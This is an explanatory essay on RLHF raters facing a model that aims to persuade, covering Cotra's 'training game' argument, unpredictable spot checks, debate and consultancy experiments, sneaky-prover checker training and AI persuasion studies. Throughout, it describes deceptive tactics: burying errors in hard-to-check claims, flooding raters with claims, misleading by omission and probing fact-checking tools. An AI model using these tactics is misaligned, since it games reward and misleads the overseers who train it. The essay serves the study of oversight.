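Giving raters more time helps most when the model can't predict how they will use it. A model that can predict this may put its error in the claim that takes longest to check, or add so many claims that a rater can check only a few in half an hour. Limiting the length of answers would let raters check a larger share of the claims in the extra time.

Fact-checking tools help raters resist a persuasive model because they bring in evidence the model didn't write. A drug label's warning against ibuprofen stays the same however well the model argues. But if the model can use the same tool, it can test its drafts and submit only those that pass. It can also make only true statements and mislead by leaving things out. If raters follow the tool's verdicts, a model that exploits one gap in the tool may get past all of them.

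Training can close the gaps that the trainers know about, but a model that aims to persuade can look for others. Calibration is even more fragile, because how often a rater is right depends on the mix of answers. In the earlier example, raters were 90% sure of 600 judgments and wrong about 60 of them. If the model produced only answers like those 60, the raters would still report 90% confidence but would be wrong every time.

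### The training game

The researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, that better feedback would change how an advanced model deceives people without removing its reason to do so. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model on a huge range of tasks, largely with human feedback. The model learns that it is a machine learning system, how its training works and what its raters tend to get wrong. Whenever the raters believe something false, repeating it earns more reward than correcting them. Training then favors a model that "plays the training game", making its behavior look as good as possible to the people who score it and knowingly disregarding their wishes when doing so earns more reward.

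One way to improve the feedback would be to have sixth graders evaluate the model's answers to third graders, ninth graders evaluate its answers to sixth graders, and so on. The hope is that the model learns to expect a better-informed judge and so treats honesty as the safest policy. Cotra accepts that this would stop some kinds of deception. But the developer eventually runs out of better-informed people, and a model that understands this can behave as if the best available raters judge every answer. It would still have a reason to mislead those raters about whatever they get wrong. For example, a model trained by the medieval Church, with its finest scholars as raters, would have gained nothing by telling them that the Earth goes around the Sun.

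Even on this account, better raters help. A model that always behaved as if the best pharmacists were reading would have to be honest about everything they could check, even with users who couldn't check anything.

The argument is theoretical and rests on strong assumptions. Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only simple precautions. She says she makes these assumptions for clarity and that they may not be true. The most disputed claim is that the model would come to pursue reward, since it might only acquire habits, including honest ones.

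One reply is that a model may learn honesty early, while its attempts to deceive are still clumsy and raters catch them. Better raters would strengthen this effect. In the ten-error example, an early model that can't predict its raters makes errors at random. Before the course, raters approve 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, so a correct answer is 40 percentage points more likely to be approved. After the course, the gap is about 80 points. If early habits last, that is a good reason to improve raters before the model can predict them.

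Cotra doubts that such habits would last once deception was consistently rewarded. The advantage of being right would shrink back to 40 points as soon as the model learned to make only omissions, and on questions where raters reject the truth, being right would become a disadvantage. Cotra also points out that a model reads a great deal about AI training before it receives any human feedback, so it may never go through an innocent early stage.

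The essay says what would change its author's mind. Researchers would have to pick an ability that a model has, reward the model for using it, and correctly predict that the model would do something else. If they could do this repeatedly, in different areas, it would be more reasonable to expect a model not to deceive even when deception would be rewarded.

### Checks that the model cannot predict

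Another reply is that raters don't have to catch every deception if getting caught is costly enough. Suppose the model doesn't know an answer. If it admits this, it earns 0.2 points on average. If it writes a confident answer with an omission, raters approve it half the time, for an average of 0.5 points. The developer now gives some answers a much deeper check and subtracts nine points whenever the check exposes a deception. If x is the chance that a deep check takes place and finds the error, deception earns on average:

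0.5 × (1 − x) − 9x

This is less than 0.2 once x is above about 3.2%. How many answers the developer must check depends on how good the checks are and whether the model can recognize them:

| Chance that a deep check finds the error | Checks that the model recognizes | Answers that need a deep check |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 4% |
| 80% | 90% | 29% |
| 5% | None | 63% |
| Any | All | No number is enough |

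The calculation uses invented points and assumes that the model answers honestly whenever it recognizes a check. But it shows why a small number of excellent, well-disguised checks may deter a model that aims to persuade better than a moderate improvement in every rating. This approach works only if a deep check can find the error. An omission that no available specialist would notice will go unpenalized however often answers are checked.

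Cotra agrees that surprise tests would probably discourage some deception, including some that people wouldn't have caught, because the model couldn't tell which opportunities were traps. But if an opportunity to cheat depends on a discovery that the model has made but no human has, the model can take it safely, because no human could have set it as a trap. Penalties may also teach the model to avoid only the deceptions that somebody might later uncover.

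### When a rater can check only part of an answer

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, by the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), shows how much a listener can achieve by checking only part of a speaker's case. It considers a worker who applies for a job and describes how well he did in two earlier ones. The employer wants to hire him only if he did well in both, but has time to call just one of his former employers. The worker will say whatever gets him hired.

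Suppose three applicants all say they did well in both jobs, but one did well only in the first, one only in the second, and one in both. If the employer turns down everyone who says this, she wrongly rejects the good applicant. If she calls only the first past employer, she wrongly hires the applicant who did well only there, and the same goes for the second. Whatever she does, her chances of making a mistake with each of the three applicants add up to at least 1. If she tosses a coin to decide whom to call, she has a 50% chance of wrongly hiring each of the two weaker applicants, which still adds up to 1.

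A rater with two claims to check and time for only one is in a similar position, except that the model can choose which claim to make false, whereas the worker can't change his record. If the rater always checks the first claim, a model that aims to persuade will put its error in the second, and the rater will miss it every time. If the rater picks at random, the rater will miss it half the time. Picking at random therefore helps the rater more than it helps the employer.

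Random checks sometimes lead to more mistakes than asking for one strong piece of evidence. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, an employer wants to accept an applicant only if their average performance over two jobs is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with every combination of performances equally likely. Checking one of the applicant's two claims at random leads to the wrong decision 25% of the time. If the employer instead asks for a single reference that shows a performance of at least two thirds, the mistake rate falls to about 17%, the lowest possible. A rater might also ask the model for its strongest piece of evidence and reject the answer unless that evidence is very strong.

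With two facts and one check, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. Suppose a share d of applicants deserve the job. Rejecting everyone is wrong for that share. Checking one claim at random is wrong for at most half of the undeserving applicants, or (1 − d)/2 of all applicants. The smaller of these two error rates is largest when d is one third, where both equal one third.

That limit is optimistic for real raters because it assumes that a check always reveals the truth, that the listener knows how common each kind of applicant is, and that there are only two facts. However, the theory leaves out penalties for lying, which a developer can impose.

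### Persuaders made to order

Researchers usually measure how people cope with a persuader by telling a person or a model to argue for a wrong answer, or by rewarding them for doing so. The results show how well a persuader can do, but not that ordinary training would make a model aim to persuade.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. Judges answered difficult questions about science fiction stories that they were not allowed to read. A consultant who had read the story argued for one of two answers, and half the time that answer was wrong. The consultant could reveal short quotations, which the system confirmed were genuine. Judges could ask as many questions as they liked, though doing so slightly lowered their score. Michael and colleagues call this "consultancy" and describe it as a worst-case version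 of RLHF.

With human consultants, judges chose the right answer 74% of the time. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were misled 40% of the time. GPT-4, then a leading model, misled them only 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges did better in those cases than when it argued for the right answer, perhaps because its bad arguments showed that it was wrong. Present models are far more capable, so the results with human consultants are probably a better guide to what a skilled persuader can do.

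In 52% of the mistakes judges made with human consultants, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. All of the quotations were genuine, so checking them would not have helped. Judges were also overconfident. They were scored with a proper scoring rule, and on average they would have scored higher by saying "50%" at the start and asking no questions.

Accuracy rose to 84% when a second expert argued for the other answer, since the opponent had an incentive to bring up what the first had left out. The study had only 19 participants, and the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began. According to Kirchner and colleagues, a later study by Khan and colleagues (2024) showed that models trained only to be persuasive, without any labels for truth, could also help non-expert judges.

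In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessing claims about COVID-19 were again more accurate after hearing from two opposing AI advisers than from one. Among judges with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose 20.0% after a single adviser and 9.9% after a debate. A persuasive model can therefore do harm without changing any verdicts, because a developer who rechecks only the ratings that judges were unsure of would miss these confident mistakes.

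In a later experiment, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two options per question (*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*). A chat partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The quiz takers knew that the partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, but they couldn't search the web.

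| Partner | Followed towards the right answer | Followed towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human, paid to persuade | 85% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% |

Some of the people who chose the wrong answer would have done so anyway, so 46% overstates the effect of the deception. But the comparison between partners is fair, and the AI's advantage was about three times as large when it was misleading people as when it was helping them. Its influence also faded as the quiz went on, apparently because people noticed it was unreliable. A model that aims to persuade raters during RLHF could avoid this by misleading them only occasionally.

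### When the checker learns from its mistakes

Developers could respond to a model that aims to persuade by training raters on the errors that fooled them. Kirchner and colleagues tested this with AI checkers. They trained a small model to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. They then trained a larger model in two roles, rewarding it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the checker rated highly and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that it rated highly. Next, they trained a new checker on examples that included the latest deceptive solutions, and repeated the process.

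Over several rounds, the sneaky model needed more and more training to fool the checker. Once the researchers had retrained a checker one-hundredth the size of the larger model, none of their attacks fooled it within 8,000 training steps. A checker one-thousandth the size stayed vulnerable to some attacks for several rounds.

The sneaky model's errors also became subtler. Early wrong solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single bad step, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. People working under a time limit became worse at spotting the errors, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed. The helpful model's solutions became easier for people to judge correctly.

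Retraining did not help when the checker was as large as the model it was checking. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky model can more easily simulate the mistakes of a checker that resembles it, though they can't rule out poor settings as the cause. If they're right, a checker is protected partly by being hard for the persuader to predict. Human raters are very different from language models, but these models have been trained on an enormous amount of text about how people think, so it isn't clear how hard people are for them to predict.

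Every problem in the experiment also had a known answer, which is not true of most human rating. The developers always knew which wrong solutions the checker had accepted, so they could train the next checker on them.

### Steering a model with ten papers

Making a model misleading doesn't require elaborate training. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 ten papers on gravitational waves from viXra, an online archive for work outside the scientific mainstream. They told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics and not to give references that led back to the archive. They did the same with ten papers on the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic.

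The altered models gave fluent but wrong answers. One attributed the fine structure constant to the best way to pack spheres, a link that physicists regard as a numerical coincidence. Two physicists scored the altered models' answers at most 2 out of 10 and the ordinary model's answers at least 6.

Specialists could therefore see through these answers easily. But the physicists had chosen the papers and written the questions, so they knew what to look for. Collins and colleagues believe that lay readers would accept the answers, and the non-physicists among them say they couldn't have spotted the problem unaided, but nobody tested this on other readers. The models also repeated what was in the papers rather than choosing errors to suit the reader. A model trying to persuade a physicist would have written something else.

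### Thirty-seven claims in one conversation

The strongest evidence that AI models are able to persuade comes from politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with elite competitive debaters, among other people. Participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the AI models. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, and moved opinions by 9.7 points.

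The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it said more, making about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their models used fewer words of certainty than people and that tone did not explain the advantage, although Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude persuaded people by sounding more certain than humans did. If the number of claims explains the advantage, raters who have learned to ignore a confident tone could still be misled by a long list of claims.

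Participants could hardly tell when those claims were false. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. If one of 37 claims were false, a rater who checked five at random would find it only about 14% of the time. Limiting the number of claims might help more than giving raters extra time. But the experiment restricted both the speed and the length of the AI's responses, so it doesn't show what a length limit would do alone.

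When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading makes little difference to a rating, because a rater records a verdict within minutes and training uses it whether or not the rater would still agree months later. However, the experiment measured opinions about policy, which have no correct answer, and people may be harder to persuade on factual questions they can look up.

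### Telling people what the model is trying to do

Raters may resist persuasion better if they expect it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies with 3,208 participants, some of whom read a short warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that the information chatbots give may be biased or selective. The warning made them less susceptible to a chatbot that tried to change their political views. A developer could give raters a similar warning at almost no cost, although the warning might also make them doubt correct answers.

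Specific information may be more useful than a general label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a simple label did little, but a card disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade and its exact instructions made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 percentage points or more on each. The researchers could disclose this because they had written the instructions. If training gave a model the aim of persuading its raters, the developer would have no instructions to show them and might not know there was anything to disclose.
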